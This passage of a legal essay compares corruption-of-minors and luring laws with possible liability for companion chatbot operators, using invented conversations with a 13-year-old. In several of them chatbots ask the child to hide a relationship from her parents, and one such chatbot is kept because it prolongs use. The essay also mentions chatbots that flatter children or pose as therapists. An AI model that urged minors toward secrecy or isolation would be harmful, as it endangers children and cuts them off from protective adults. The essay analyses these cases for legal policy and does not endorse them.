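Slocum was a priest and Gavin Cerco was a coach, and both positions encouraged children to trust them. Pennsylvania treats some breaches of trust as an aggravating factor. An amendment in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *2025 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2025) calls for a sentencing enhancement when a mandated reporter of child abuse commits felony corruption of minors.

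A girl may trust a chatbot as much as she would trust a coach. But if it misleads her, the people responsible are a product manager and some engineers she has never heard of. They did wrong by releasing a product that behaves badly in some share of its conversations, which looks more like a product defect than a betrayal of her trust.

The difference affects what counts as an excuse. A priest who asked one boy in fifty to deceive his mother would not be excused because he spared the other forty-nine. The safer of the invented company's two chatbots also advised secrecy in one conversation in fifty, but it is possible that the company had done everything reasonable to prevent this. A court would ask what a further reduction would have cost and whether a safer design was available. A safer design was plainly available for the copy that advised secrecy in 12% of conversations, because the company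 had already built the other chatbot.

Product law is also better suited to a company that learns of a problem and does nothing. CHILD USA argues that once a company recognises a hazard, "failure to redesign is not ignorance, it is negligence". MacCarthy makes a similar point about disclaimers by imagining a carmaker that announces its brakes sometimes fail and tells drivers not to rely on them. Nobody would accept this, and rejecting it would not require deciding whether the carmaker had betrayed anyone.

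Some companies invite personal trust by offering characters that pose as therapists or promise always to be there. The comparison with a coach fits these companies better, but consumer law can treat a false promise as deception without any finding about the child's morals.

### Whose sense of decency

The tendency test relies on a sense of decency that most people share. Donohue doubted that people have a "commonly shared sense" of what corrupts a minor, even for human conduct, and there has been little time for one to form about chatbots. *Randall* allows for moral standards that vary slightly from one generation to the next, but a company that designs a chatbot this year may have to guess what a jury will find indecent two years from now.

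People agree about some of the conduct. The 44 attorneys general, from both parties, said they were "uniformly revolted" by Meta's policy on romance with children. Washington, Connecticut, Georgia and New York all restrict requests for secrecy in some form, which suggests a norm is developing against those too. The states agree much less about praise. New York bans any flattery, while the other three restrict it only when it is excessive and meets a further condition.

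Without a settled norm, jurors may decide based on how they feel about AI, much as Wecht suspected that disapproval of cross-dressing had decided *Cerco*. A juror who finds artificial friends repellent might vote to convict an operator over messages that would seem harmless from a relative.

### Four conversations under five standards

The following invented conversations show how much the choice of standard matters. In each, the child is 13 and has given her real age.

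- **The man.** He asks a girl to keep their online talks secret because he plans to meet her and abuse her. He has not mentioned sex or the meeting.
- **The unexamined chatbot.** A companion chatbot makes the same request unprompted. Nobody at the company knows that it does this.
- **The tested chatbot.** The same chatbot makes the same request after a senior manager has read the test results and kept the feature because it prolongs use.
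- **The abused girl.** A girl tells a chatbot that her stepfather is abusing her. It advises her to confide in a teacher before she tells her mother.

The table considers the man's liability in the first column and the operator's in the others. It treats the state chatbot laws as already in force. The recklessness row uses an invented offence: encouraging a minor to hide a relationship from her parents, or offering a chatbot that does so, while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm. (The GUARD Act has a similar fault level but does not cover secrecy.)

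| Standard | The man | The unexamined chatbot | The tested chatbot | The abused girl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency (Pennsylvania) | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Arguable | Not guilty |
| Purpose (Canada) | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge (New Hampshire's chatbot offence) | Does not apply to him | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Recklessness (invented offence) | Guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
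| Listed conduct (state chatbot laws) | Does not apply to him | Depends on the state and the company's precautions | Probably liable | Probably not liable, with some doubt in Georgia |

New Hampshire's chatbot offence covers nobody in this case. The man is not an operator, and secrecy is not on the law's list of acts. A separate paragraph of the same law makes it a felony to solicit a child under 16 for sexual penetration, but the man has not asked for anything yet. The manager knows more than most operators would, but the offence still doesn't cover him because he knows about a pattern rather than a particular message aimed at a listed act.

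The purpose test gives the same result for both chatbots. The manager's decision makes him far more blameworthy than a colleague who never saw the results, but it does not give him a sexual purpose. The recklessness offence distinguishes between the two chatbots, so it is the one of the five that best reflects what the company did wrong.

Under the tendency test, the case against the tested chatbot's manager is close. He is an adult, he acted deliberately and he was arguably reckless. But prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that keeping a software feature is an act that tends to corrupt a child he has never met, and a jury would have to find that act indecent.

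Listed-conduct rules do not cover the man because they apply only to operators. This matters little, since luring law was written for people like him, but it means that listed-conduct rules cannot replace luring law. Listed-conduct rules are also the only ones that might make an operator liable for the unexamined chatbot. In New York, the company could not defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures.

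The old statute handles the last column surprisingly well. The chatbot might use the same words as the man, such as "don't tell your mother yet", and a rule banning those words would condemn good advice. The tendency test lets a jury consider why the secret is justified. Most people would approve of sending an abused child to a teacher, whom Pennsylvania law requires to report suspected abuse.

The offence of concealing a child, which the Pennsylvania Superior Court quoted in *Slocum*, has an express exception for "a reasonable response to domestic violence or child abuse". If an adult may sometimes hide a child from an abusive home, it would be odd to punish an operator whose chatbot only told the child to speak to a teacher. The corruption statute has no such exception, but its community standard provides one. Georgia's rule on secrets is less helpful than the tendency test here, though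 it is clearer in most cases.

### What carries over from the old offences

The laws on luring and corruption of minors do not require explicit content and can apply before a child has come to harm, and a rule for chatbots can work the same way.

Attention to the whole course of dealing should also carry over. Wecht reproduced all the messages in evidence in *Cerco* because he thought the majority's one-paragraph summary had picked out the most damning parts. A full record can also count against the accused, as when a compliment that seems harmless is the fortieth that week. In the abused girl's case, the full record is what distinguishes protection from manipulation. CHILD USA wants companies to look for patterns such as isolation and requests for secrecy, as well as banned words. Operators are well placed to do this because they hold the conversations. The drawback is that a person or another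 piece of software has to read what children write in confidence.

The community standard should not carry over to chatbots, despite its good result for the abused girl, because a written exception for children in danger would protect her more reliably than a jury's instincts. The focus on morals should not carry over either, because a lonely child mostly risks losing her friends, her sleep and her willingness to ask an adult for help, and a law can name those losses directly.

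The strict rule on age is harder to judge. It would remove an operator's reason to avoid learning who its users are. But a man charged with corrupting a 13-year-old has usually met her or at least chosen to write to her, whereas an operator may have millions of users it has never seen. To be sure of their ages, it would have to check everyone. Martone, who wants developers held liable, warns that the main ways of checking age involve face scans, identity documents or bank details. Martone also warns that losing anonymity could endanger the gay teenagers and others who most need somewhere private to ask for help.
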